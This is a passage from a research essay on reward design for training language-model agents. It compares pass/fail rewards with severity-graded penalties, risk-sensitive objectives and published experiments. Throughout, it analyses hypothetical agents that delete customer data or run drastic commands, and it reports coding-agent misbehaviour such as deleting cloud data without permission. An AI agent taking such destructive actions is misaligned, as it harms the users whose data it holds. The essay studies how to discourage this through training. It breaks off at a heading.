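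Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing penalties for bad behaviour. They trained small models to call software tools in a fixed format. With mild penalties, the models kept adding unwanted text around the call, filled in arbitrary values when unsure, and made extra calls as a hedge. The models quickly stopped adding unwanted text when any response containing it received a reward of 0.

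Paprunia and colleagues conclude that strict rewards work better than soft ones, but they give no figures for the runs with mild penalties, and their final reward was still graded. A response in the right format earned 0.125 for valid syntax, up to 0.375 for choosing the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, with a deduction for extra calls. The final reward also penalized unwanted text more heavily than before, giving zero even to a response with a perfect call. The result therefore supports heavier penalties for serious violations at least as well as it supports a pure pass/fail reward.

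These experiments are good evidence that adding levels to a reward does not by itself improve a model. But they all measured correctness rather than harm, so none of them tested whether grading failures by harm makes them milder.

### Random labelling

A pass/fail reward can reflect severity if the labels are assigned partly at random. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) describes a method that rescales each rollout's return to a number Y between 0 and 1, then labels the rollout a pass with probability Y and a failure otherwise. The probability of a pass label equals the average of Y, so a policy that maximizes this success rate also maximizes the average return. A defender of pass/fail training could argue that developers can account for severity by changing how they assign the labels, while keeping the same kind of objective.

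In the database example, the grades run from −50 to 1, so Y = (grade + 50)/51.

| Outcome | Grade | Chance of a pass label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean pass | 1 | 100% |
| Harmless failure | 0 | 98.0% |
| Pass that deletes customer data | −49 | 2.0% |
| Failure that deletes customer data | −50 | 0% |

Policy A now gets a pass label 99.8% of the time, and B and C each get one 98.8% of the time. The pass rates rank the policies in the same order as the average grades do.

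However, random labels nearly remove the contrast between succeeding and failing harmlessly. Suppose an agent repairs the database cleanly half the time and fails harmlessly the other half. With the ordinary verifier, one exact round of rejection sampling would keep only the repairs, so the new policy would always succeed. With random labels, 98% of the harmless failures also count as passes, so the success rate rises from 50% to only 50.5%.

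Russo gives a similar example in which two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the starting policy chooses them equally often, one round closes only 1% of the gap between that policy and always choosing the better action. Russo proves that the relative improvement depends on how much the chance of success varies between actions compared with its average, so the policy barely changes when every common action is almost equally likely to succeed.

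Destructive actions are an exception because they rarely or never get a pass label. One exact round would eliminate B's deletions and cut C's from 1% of rollouts to 0.02%. The agent would learn very quickly not to delete data, even though it would learn to repair the database very slowly.

These labels would cause problems for GRPO too. For policy A, about 97% of groups of 16 would contain only pass labels and produce no update. In a group with a single fail label, the rollout with that label would get an advantage of −3.87, whether it was a deletion or a harmless failure that happened to be labeled a fail.

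A developer who has the grades can use them directly as rewards and get the same average without the added randomness. Russo introduces random labels to extend a proof to graded returns, and notes that in practice people usually set a threshold and count every return above it as a pass. A threshold can sharpen the contrast, but it changes the objective. In the database example, no single threshold can separate all three outcomes. A threshold between 0 and 1 treats harmless failures and deletions the same, and one between −49 and 0 treats clean passes and harmless failures the same.

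### How much depends on reaching p = 1

Perhaps the strongest argument for training on the success rate alone is that a perfect success rate leaves no failures to rank. This argument applies even if the developer cares about severity. If every pass is harmless and gets the top grade, the best policy always passes, whatever lower grades the failures get. Grading failures by severity can affect which failures occur during training, but not which policy is best.

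Published training runs often stop far short of that point. After training with binary rewards, Li and colleagues' models solved between 22.9% and 46.4% of new programming problems. With the penalty strength used in the experiment, Mroueh's formula predicts a success rate near 100% on any problem that the starting model solves even once in a thousand attempts. The measured average was 37.5%, and Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. These were small models, and stronger ones do much better on many tasks. For example, the pass rate on VeriHarm-Bench was 95.1%.

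Even a 95% success rate can be far too low if the remaining failures are severe. Policy A passes 90% of the time and has an average grade of 0.90. A policy whose failures all delete customer data would need to pass 99.8% of the time to match that average. At that rate, about 97% of groups of 16 contain no failures, so GRPO can rarely correct the ones that remain.

Singh and colleagues found that choosing prompts with a predicted success rate near one half improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, for the same number of generated tokens. This is a sensible way to raise the average success rate, but it also means training less on prompts that the model almost always passes, where the rare failure may be destructive.

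A perfect success rate would not remove harmful passes either. Suppose training turned all of policy C's failures into clean passes and left its deletions unchanged. The new policy would have p = 1 and would still delete customer data in 1% of rollouts. Its average grade would be 0.50, compared with A's 0.90, even though its pass/fail reward could not go any higher.

A stricter verifier is worth writing for every kind of damage a developer can anticipate and check for. But when the verifier counts C's deletions as failures, training discourages them only as strongly as it discourages giving up without touching the database.

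## The case for risk-sensitive and distributional training

In an average, many good outcomes can offset a rare terrible one, so some researchers would train on more of the return distribution than its mean. But with a pass/fail reward, the return on one prompt has only two possible values. A richer distribution has to come from another source, and that source determines what the "worst outcomes" are.

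This view combines two ideas. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict how likely different future returns are, rather than only their average. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to C51 (2017), which divides the range of returns into a fixed set of values and predicts a probability for each. QR-DQN, from the same year, predicts quantiles instead, and IQN (2018) approximates the whole quantile function. Risk-sensitive training gives some outcomes more weight in the objective than their frequency alone would. A developer can adopt either idea without the other. For example, a network that predicts the whole distribution may still be used with a policy that maximizes the average return.

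### CVaR on continuous scores

Risk-sensitive training works most naturally when the reward already measures how bad an outcome is. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model scores each response. In the paper's safety experiments, the scoring model gives each response a continuous harmfulness score. Responses to the same prompt therefore receive many different scores, and the worst tenth are the most harmful, at least according to the scoring model.

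They build on risk-averse RLHF (2024), which maximizes CVaR on each prompt and then averages over prompts. The quantity in the tail is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. To optimize it, they use a standard formula for the CVaR of a return Z:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here η is a threshold near the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and any shortfall below it is multiplied by 1/α. A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt. The policy also receives α as an input, so a user can choose a cautious or relaxed setting without retraining the model.

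The choice of α made the most difference to the worst responses. Liu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model with the older method at several fixed values of α and measured its safety score, where higher is safer. The worst fifth of responses averaged 8.48 with α = 0.1 and 5.57 with α = 0.9, while the worst four-fifths averaged 9.14 and 8.74. On a test of toxic text, the average toxicity score in the worst fifth was 0.105 with α = 0.1 and 0.292 with α = 0.9. Their single adjustable model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each α.

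This is good evidence that CVaR can reduce the worst outcomes, as measured by the reward. It is weaker evidence that it reduces actual harm, because the main evaluation also relied on learned scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that optimizing such scores can produce superficial improvements.

If a pass/fail verdict replaced the harm score, the method could no longer identify harmful responses. The drift penalty would still make the returns vary, but the variation would depend on how much more likely the new model was than the original to produce each response.

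### Bundles of questions

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep the pass/fail reward but add it up over several questions to get a distribution, since they acknowledge that one question's binary feedback carries very little distributional information. A bundle of five questions can score anything from 0 to 5.

In the main experiments, the model writes 10 responses to each question. The algorithm shuffles each question's responses and puts one in each of 10 bundles, so with five questions, each bundle holds five responses and every response appears once. The algorithm also keeps running estimates of two quantiles of the bundle scores, q_α and q_β, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. It raises an estimate when less than the target share of bundles (20% for q_α, 80% for q_β) scores below it, and lowers the estimate when more than that share does.

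A bundle with score R then gets the advantage

$$A(R)=\begin{cases}0 & R\ge q_\beta\\ R-q_\beta & q_\alpha\le R<q_\beta\\ q_\alpha-q_\beta-(1+\omega)(q_\alpha-R) & R<q_\alpha\end{cases}$$

where ω, set to 0.5, adds weight to the lowest scores. If the two quantiles are 2 and 4, the advantages are:

| Bundle score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advantage | −5 | −3.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

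All five responses in a bundle share its advantage, so in a bundle that scores 1, the correct response gets −3.5, just like the four wrong ones. Over many shuffles, correct responses still average a higher advantage than wrong ones, because each one raises the score of its bundle. A pass raises the bundle's advantage by 1.5 if at most one of the other four responses passes, by 1 if two or three pass, and not at all if all four pass. Training therefore puts more weight on success where the model is mostly failing.

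The low tail here consists of hard questions, which Ren and colleagues describe as those the model has not yet mastered. A bundle with five harmless failures scores 0 and gets an advantage of −5. A bundle with four clean repairs and one deleted customer table scores 4 and gets an advantage of 0. A nominally risk-averse method can therefore penalize the harmless bundle without penalizing the destructive one.

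On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 46.7% after RiskPO training, compared with 40.4% after GRPO and 43.9% after DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO. Some of the largest gains were on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, so RiskPO's 6.7-point lead over DAPO on the 2024 test amounts to two problems. During training, RiskPO's average reward was almost the same as GRPO's, but its low-tail measures were higher and the model's outputs stayed more varied.

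On two easier mathematics tests, the method averaged 68.3% with bundles of five questions, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. With one question per bundle, it averaged 65.8%, slightly below GRPO. This fits the argument that a risk measure can distinguish little between outcomes when a single prompt can only pass or fail.

Ren and colleagues also see a benefit in updating on questions whose responses all fail, which GRPO does not do. But the 10 failures get different advantages only because the shuffle grouped them with different responses to other questions. The differences don't measure how close each failure was to a correct answer or how much damage it did.

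### Networks that predict distributions

Q♯, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a second network to steer it. In their experiments, a network with 1 billion parameters can steer a model with 70 billion. At each partial output x, the network predicts the distribution of the reward Z that the original model would get if it added a token y and then finished the response. The steered model chooses tokens with probability

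$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Z/\eta}\big]$$

where π_ref is the original model and η, now a different quantity from the CVaR threshold, controls how closely the steered model stays to it. To collect training data, the steered model writes the start of a response, the original model takes over at a random point, and the verifier scores the result. Further rounds repeat this with the improved steering. C51 has to train on its own predictions for later steps, but Q♯ learns directly from final rewards, which makes training more stable.

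For a pass/fail reward, the network predicts one number, the probability q that the response will pass. It trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. For other rewards, it can predict a histogram, with a probability for each range of values. In the pass/fail case, the multiplier for a token becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Z/\eta}\big] = 1 + q\,\big(e^{1/\eta}-1\big)$$

so everything the network has learned about the reward enters through q.

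An older method, CD, estimates the same q but uses e^(q/η) as the multiplier. Suppose one token has a 50% chance of leading to a pass and another has a 25% chance. At η = 0.1, the first token's multiplier is about twice the second's under Q♯ and about 12 times the second's under CD. CD can therefore move further from the original model than is optimal for the objective. On school mathematics problems, Q♯ was more accurate than earlier methods of this type and stayed closer to the original model.

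Zhou and colleagues also tested path-finding in a star-shaped graph, where ordinary pre-training teaches the model to pick one of the d branches at random, so it succeeds only 1/d of the time. REINFORCE did not improve on this, but Q♯ reached near-perfect accuracy. CD did about as well, so predicting a distribution was not necessary for that result. Q♯ still maximizes the average reward minus a drift penalty, and with pass/fail rewards its benefit is a better estimate of the chance of passing.

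DVPO modifies the critic in PPO. At each token, three prediction heads each output 200 quantiles of the future return, and the method averages the three sets. Extra terms in the critic's loss discourage the lowest tenth of the predictions from spreading out more than the training target does, and encourage spread at the top.

Zhu and colleagues want to limit the effect of wrong rewards. In their mathematics and science experiments, the reference answer was the majority vote among five answers from the original model, so the verifier sometimes rejected correct responses. They describe the lower tail as "noisy negative deviations" and aim to dampen it. This approach is almost the opposite of treating the tail as a warning of disaster.

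With a pass/fail reward and no discounting, the lower tail of the true return distribution contains no information about how severe the failures are. If a partial output has a 70% chance of passing, the lowest tenth of its return quantiles are all zero, however much damage the failures did. Any spread the critic predicts there comes from estimation error, so reducing it can make the critic more accurate but cannot help it identify which failures are harmful.

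The policy never receives the distribution either. DVPO computes an advantage for each quantile and then takes their average:

$$A_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} A_{t,j}$$

where M is the number of quantiles. Because the calculation for each quantile only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, the result is the same as calculating the ordinary advantage from the average predictions. The shape of the distribution can affect how well the critic learns, but two distributions with the same average give the policy the same signal.

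DVPO improved accuracy, but unevenly. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7% across seven mathematics and science tests with DVPO, 34.7% with PPO and 36.8% with the best alternative. More than half of the lead over that alternative came from the 2024 AIME problems. With a noisy learned reward for customer dialogues, GRPO reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 28.8%, while DVPO raised it slightly to 86.8%. These results support distributional critics as a defence against noisy rewards, but the experiments did not test whether they reduce harm.

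### Rewarding the upper tail

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, TailRL, that uses the whole distribution of a continuous reward but favours its upper end. Let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds a threshold τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under p(τ). TailRL takes a logarithm first:

$$J_{\text{mean}}=\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

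The derivative of log p is 1/p, so compared with the average, a threshold that only 1% of rollouts exceed gets 100 times the weight, and one that nearly all rollouts exceed gets about the same weight as before.

With a pass/fail reward, exceeding any threshold means passing, so the objective becomes log p, where p is the probability of passing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses this objective to give more weight to prompts with low success rates.

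In practice, the method estimates these weights from a group of rollouts. At each threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts whose rewards exceed that threshold, so a rollout that alone exceeds a high threshold gets all of the credit there. A rollout's weight is its total credit across all thresholds. The method then subtracts the group's average weight from each weight.

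In one test, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite slow C++ programs so that they ran faster. A wrong program received a reward of 0 and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's rewrites were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or a similar method, RLOO, learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their outputs were correct, but their average reward was just under 1. The model trained with TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92. When the researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and kept the best, the average speed-up was 7.7 times with TailRL and slightly less than 1 with the other two methods.

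TailRL's programs were also wrong more often than those of the models that copied. That trade-off was worthwhile here because a wrong program had no consequence beyond the lost reward. The same risk-taking would be dangerous in a live database if the reward did not reflect how much harm the failures caused.

### Applying the methods to graded repairs

With pass/fail rewards, RiskPO and TailRL mainly change how much weight different prompts get, while Q♯ and DVPO improve the estimates that guide the model. All four could also use a reward that records severity, but they would respond to a rare disaster in different ways. In the database example, such a reward would give 1 for a clean repair, 0 for a harmless failure and −50 for a failure that deletes customer data.

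TailRL works for any bounded range of rewards, so it can use these grades directly. Policy B exceeds every threshold between −50 and 0 in the 99% of rollouts that don't delete data. These thresholds, which separate deletion from harmless failure, get a weight of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The thresholds between 0 and 1, which separate harmless failure from a clean repair, get 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The size of the penalty still counts, because 50 points' worth of thresholds separate deletion from harmless failure, but the rarity of deletion adds only about 1% to their weight.

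The table compares this with the average grade and CVaR. To keep the scales similar, the TailRL row adds up the log-probabilities over the 51-point range without dividing by its width.

| Objective on the grades | Policy A | Policy B | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average grade | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TailRL, total over thresholds | −0.105 | −0.608 | 0.503 |
| CVaR, α = 0.20 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 2.50 |
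| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.00 | −10.00 | 10.00 |

TailRL separates A from B by almost exactly as much as the ordinary average does. The two methods also give similar results within a single group of 16. If the group contains 14 clean repairs, one harmless failure and one deletion, subtracting the group's average grade gives the deletion an advantage of −47.75, and TailRL gives it −51 on the same scale.

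DVPO would also come close to the average. Its critic could represent a 1% chance of deletion with the lowest two of its 200 quantiles, but averaging the quantiles into one number would leave the policy with the same half-point difference between A and B.

Q♯'s formula assumes that the model's own choice of tokens is the only source of randomness. If B's deletions come from commands that the model can choose to avoid, ideal steering at η = 10 would cut them from 1% of rollouts to about 0.006%. But if the same harmless-looking command sometimes deletes data because of conditions the model cannot see, the formula underestimates the danger. Averaging e^(Z/η) gives more weight to high rewards, so at η = 10 a command with B's outcomes would score only 0.09 below one with A's, even though their average grades differ by 0.50.

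RiskPO would respond more strongly. With the quantiles still at 2 and 4, four clean repairs and one deletion would give a bundle score of −46 and an advantage of −74, instead of 0 under the pass/fail reward. But the four clean repairs would share that penalty, so training would need many shuffles to isolate the response that caused it.

Of these objectives, only CVaR gives a deletion much more weight for being among the worst few outcomes. At α = 0.05, each deletion counts 20 times as much as it does in the average. But outcomes outside the tail don't affect CVaR. At that setting, policy A scores 0, the same as an agent that never attempts a repair, because the worst 5% of outcomes for both are harmless failures. A developer would have to combine CVaR with the average grade to give the agent an incentive to attempt repairs.

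## The case for penalties graded by severity

When penalties are graded by severity, the average reward is enough to separate policy A, which never deletes customer data, from B and C, which do. A developer can therefore account for severity in the reward without changing the objective. The results then depend on the penalties someone chooses, such as 50 points for a deletion.

### What extra levels restore

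If a reward has K possible values, K − 1 of their probabilities can vary freely. The grades for the database repair take four values (1, 0, −49 and −50), so three probabilities can vary freely, instead of only the success rate as with a pass/fail reward.

However, the penalty for a deletion has to differ in size from the points for passing. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 50, a pass that deleted data would score 0, the same as a harmless failure, and the reward would again not distinguish the two outcomes.

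| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Deletion rate | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Average grade | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the grade | 0.30 | 5.07 | 4.97 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | −5.0 | −4.9 |

A's worst tenth consists of harmless failures. B's worst tenth contains the 1% of rollouts that score −50 and another 9% that score 0, so its average is (0.01 × (−50) + 0.09 × 0)/0.10 = −5. For C, the same calculation with −49 gives −4.9. C's deletions are no less harmful than B's, but they score one point higher because the repair also succeeded.

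The grades also change the training update. Take a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the policy's average reward from each rollout's reward. With a pass/fail reward, all of B's failures get an advantage of −0.9. With grades, a harmless failure gets −0.4 and a deletion gets −50.4. For C, the sign changes as well, because its deletions occur in passing rollouts. Their advantage goes from +0.1 to −49.4, so training now discourages them. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes these sizes.)

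### The price of a deletion

For a policy with success rate p and deletion rate d, the average grade is

$$J = p - 50d$$

A change to the policy raises the average only if

$$\Delta p > 50\,\Delta d$$

Extra risk is therefore worthwhile only if the success rate rises by more than 50 times as much as the deletion rate. Suppose a bolder repair method would raise A's success rate from 90% to 95%. It is worth using if it deletes data in fewer than one rollout in 1,000. Even if the method always succeeded, the limit would be one rollout in 500.

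A developer can also use the formula to compare each policy with doing nothing. An agent that never touches the database scores 0 and B scores 0.40, so under these grades using B is better than leaving the database broken. A developer who disagrees needs a deletion penalty above 90 points, because at B's rates a penalty of 90 brings the average to 0 (0.90 − 0.01 × 90 = 0).

One way to choose the penalty is to ask the developer what risk of deletion would make them indifferent between running an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and leaving the database alone. If the answer is one in 1,000, the penalty for a deletion should be 900 points.

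### Marginal deterrence

Economists have long studied a similar problem in criminal law. Punishing every offence as heavily as possible can backfire, even if heavier punishment costs little more to impose. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published as a journal article in 1970) explains why. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has decided on an assault has no further reason to stop short of murder. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Stigler argues that expected penalties should rise with the size of the offence, so that a larger crime never brings an extra net gain. Economists call the effect of that rise marginal deterrence.

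A pass/fail reward provides no marginal deterrence among failures, because it scores them all the same. When the alternative is certain failure, it favours any action with some chance of success, however destructive. Suppose an agent has tried every safe repair and can either stop, which earns 0, or run a drastic command that has a 5% chance of fixing the database and a 30% chance of failing and wiping the customer table. With a pass/fail reward, the command earns 0.05 on average, so training favours it. If the reward is graded and wiping the table scores −50, the command earns 0.05 − 50 × 0.30 = −14.95 on average, so training favours stopping.

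A single heavy penalty for all violations has a similar flaw. If a rollout's penalty is set at 50 whether the agent reads a forbidden file, deletes a table, or does both, an agent that has already read the file gets no further penalty for deleting the table.

The analogy is limited because Stigler's offenders weigh the penalties before they act, while training changes how likely a model is to repeat what it has already done. The agent has to delete something during training before the size of the penalty for deletion has any effect.

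Marginal deterrence also has a drawback. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, point out that a lighter penalty for armed robbery gives robbers a reason not to kill, but also makes robbery more attractive to people who would otherwise have committed no crime. Their own argument for lighter penalties depends on police being unable to investigate everyone at once, which isn't a problem in training if the verifier checks every rollout. But the trade-off applies to any reward with a lowest possible value. If the maximum penalty is 50 and a deletion receives it, the penalty for reading the forbidden file has to be smaller so that deletion is punished more severely. Without that limit, the developer could keep the penalty for reading the file at 50 and set the penalty for a deletion at 2,500.

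The mildest harms may not need a penalty. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, assume that the authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate, which is similar to a verifier scoring every rollout. They conclude that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A developer might likewise leave a stray temporary file unpenalized. Their model supports this only loosely, because it includes the costs of prosecution and punishment, which have no direct counterpart in a training reward.

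### When the average is enough

A penalty chosen by asking what risks a developer would accept already includes the developer's attitude to risk. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, such penalties are utilities, and the right policy has the highest average utility. Adding a risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) would then count risk aversion twice.

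Suppose the developer adds CVaR at α = 0.10 to the average grade. For policies like A and B, which fail at least 10% of the time and delete data only when they fail, CVaR equals −50d/0.10, or −500d. The combined objective is then p − 550d, so a developer who thought a deletion was as bad as 50 lost repairs would be training the agent as if it were as bad as 550.

For a more reliable agent, the same CVaR can add nothing. Let m be the average grade, and suppose that less than a fraction α of rollouts fall short of the top grade of 1. All the shortfall, which averages 1 − m per rollout, then lies inside the tail, so

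$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 - \frac{1-m}{\alpha}$$

This rises with m, so it ranks policies in the same order as the average does. If the agent makes clean repairs 95% of the time, only an α below 0.05 could give a different ranking.

A risk measure is more useful when the grades measure the amount of damage rather than how much the developer minds it. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every 1,000 records it deletes. One policy deletes 1,000 records in 10% of rollouts, and another deletes 100,000 in 0.1%. Both lose 0.1 points on average, but in the worst 1% of rollouts, the first loses 1 point on average and the second loses 10. A developer who particularly fears large losses could use this average over the worst rollouts, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

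The developer could also make the penalty rise faster than the number of records lost. If losing twice as many records does more than twice the harm, as Stigler assumes of theft, this grading is justified and the average will again be enough. An advantage is that a deletion gets the same penalty however rare it is, whereas its weight in CVaR depends on whether it falls in the worst fraction α.

Neither approach accounts for the risk of many agents failing together. If B makes 10,000 repairs a day and its deletions are independent, it will delete data about 100 times on a typical day. If a shared fault causes the deletions instead, there might be none on 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The second case could be much worse for the company, but each rollout still has a 1% risk, so the average grade and the per-rollout CVaR are the same in both cases.

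### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5, a widely used model, with a reward that depends on severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Earlier models such as o3 learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked poorly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, o3 fully answered a neutral, technical question about the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

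The new method scores the response instead of the request. One reward model gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1. A response that follows the content policy gets 1, a severe or definitive violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets something in between. A second model gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The reward is the product:

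$$r = h \times s$$

The scores in this table are invented to show how the product behaves.

| Response to a dual-use request | h | s | r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant answer | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

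The grading is finest at the mild end of the scale. All severe violations get 0, however much harm they could do, and so does a useless answer. A model that commits a severe violation therefore loses only the reward that a better response would have earned. Suppose a detailed answer would earn 0.9 if safe and 0 if it turned out to be a severe violation, while a safe overview would earn 0.7. The detailed answer has the higher average reward as long as the risk of a severe violation is below 22%. If severe violations were penalized 50 points, that limit would be about 0.4%.

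Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In the first, which was controlled, they trained two models with the same architecture, pre-training data and general recipe, and changed only the safety training. In the second, they compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, training data and overall ability.

Yuan and colleagues ran all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had automated graders score the responses. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safe responses also became more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale when the prompt was malicious. The new model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think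 the extra failures were probably less severe.

A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's content policy, rated the harmfulness of the unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. In both comparisons, the unsafe responses from safe-completion models were more often rated negligible or low.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions when they rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy.

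| Human ratings | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Change in responses rated 0 | | −33% | | −50% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of responses on the unsafe half of the scale fell by roughly a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share that were clearly unsafe fell by a third. The worst failures declined somewhat faster than failures in general, which is consistent with the case for grading.

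On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had a moderate or high potential for harm (11.0% moderate, 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These are released models, so the difference could come from GPT-5's other improvements. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completions matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

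Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading. OpenAI also changed the supervised training before reinforcement learning to teach models to choose between a full answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. It rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to focus on whether a response would make harm materially easier, and it rewarded helpful refusals during reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could make failures milder, because a model that has learned to give general information instead of instructions will probably reveal less when it makes a mistake. A direct test would compare the graded safety score with a score of either 0 or 1 and keep everything else the same.

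A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a pass/fail measure as its main metric for safe completions: the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. For coding agents, it graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's behaviour reached level 3 in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. Behaviour at level 1 or 2 fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. A single misbehaviour rate would have hidden this difference. But OpenAI describes changes throughout Astra's training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of graded penalties in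 particular.

### Penalties in a psychiatric interview

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) set explicit penalties for different harms. They used GRPO to train a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to interview simulated psychiatric patients, suggest diagnoses and propose a plan of care. A larger Gemini model scored each finished interview and checked it for eight serious failures, divided into two groups.

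| Group | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---:|
| Critical | Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 3.0 |
| Critical | Inventing facts | 2.0 |
| Critical | Giving treatment instructions before finishing the assessment | 2.0 |
| Critical | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
| Red-team | Missing warning signs of acute harm | 2.0 |
| Red-team | Accepting inappropriate requests | 2.0 |
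| Red-team | Leaving out a critical question | 1.5 |
| Red-team | Underrating how urgently the patient needs care | 1.5 |

Only the largest penalty in each group counts. The reward is

$$R = 3R_{\text{clinical}} - \max F_{\text{critical}} - \max F_{\text{red-team}} - E$$

where R_clinical is the quality of the interview, from 0 to 1, and E covers technical errors and excessive length. The result cannot go above 3 or below −6.

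The penalty for an unsafe treatment recommendation is as large as the maximum clinical score. Some of the other penalties are harder to defend. Underrating urgency can mean not sending a patient in a life-threatening crisis to emergency care, yet the penalty is only 1.5. That is less than the penalty for inventing a fact, and compares with 1.0 for an interview that runs past 40 turns. The clinical score also covers urgency and safety planning, so underrating urgency lowers the total score by more than 1.5, but the penalties alone don't follow the order of harm that many people would expect.

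Schmidgall and colleagues count only the largest penalty in each group to avoid penalizing related failures twice. An agent that misses the warning signs of a crisis will often underrate its urgency too. But counting only the largest penalty also removes some of the incentive to avoid further failures. Once the agent has missed a warning sign and received a penalty of 2.0, underrating the urgency adds nothing to the penalty, though it can still lower the clinical score.

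The trained model was safer than the original in 256 simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes. It underrated urgency in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5% before training. Unsafe treatment recommendations fell from 6.2% to 0.8%, and missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. In ordinary simulated interviews, the share with invented facts fell from 46.5% to 3.1%.

Independent psychiatrists also scored the trained model higher than the original in 76.7% of 60 pairs of interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients. They found an inappropriate treatment in 11.7% of the trained model's interviews and 20.0% of the original's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

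Serious errors fell substantially after training with graded penalties, but the results don't show that the grading caused this, because Schmidgall and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a version trained with equal penalties for all failures. Errors with larger penalties also didn't always fall more. In the cases designed to provoke mistakes, unsafe treatments had the largest penalty and the largest relative fall, 87%. But missed warning signs, with a penalty of 2.0, fell by only 43%, while underrated urgency, with a penalty of 1.5, fell by 58%.

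### Who sets the grades, and on what scale

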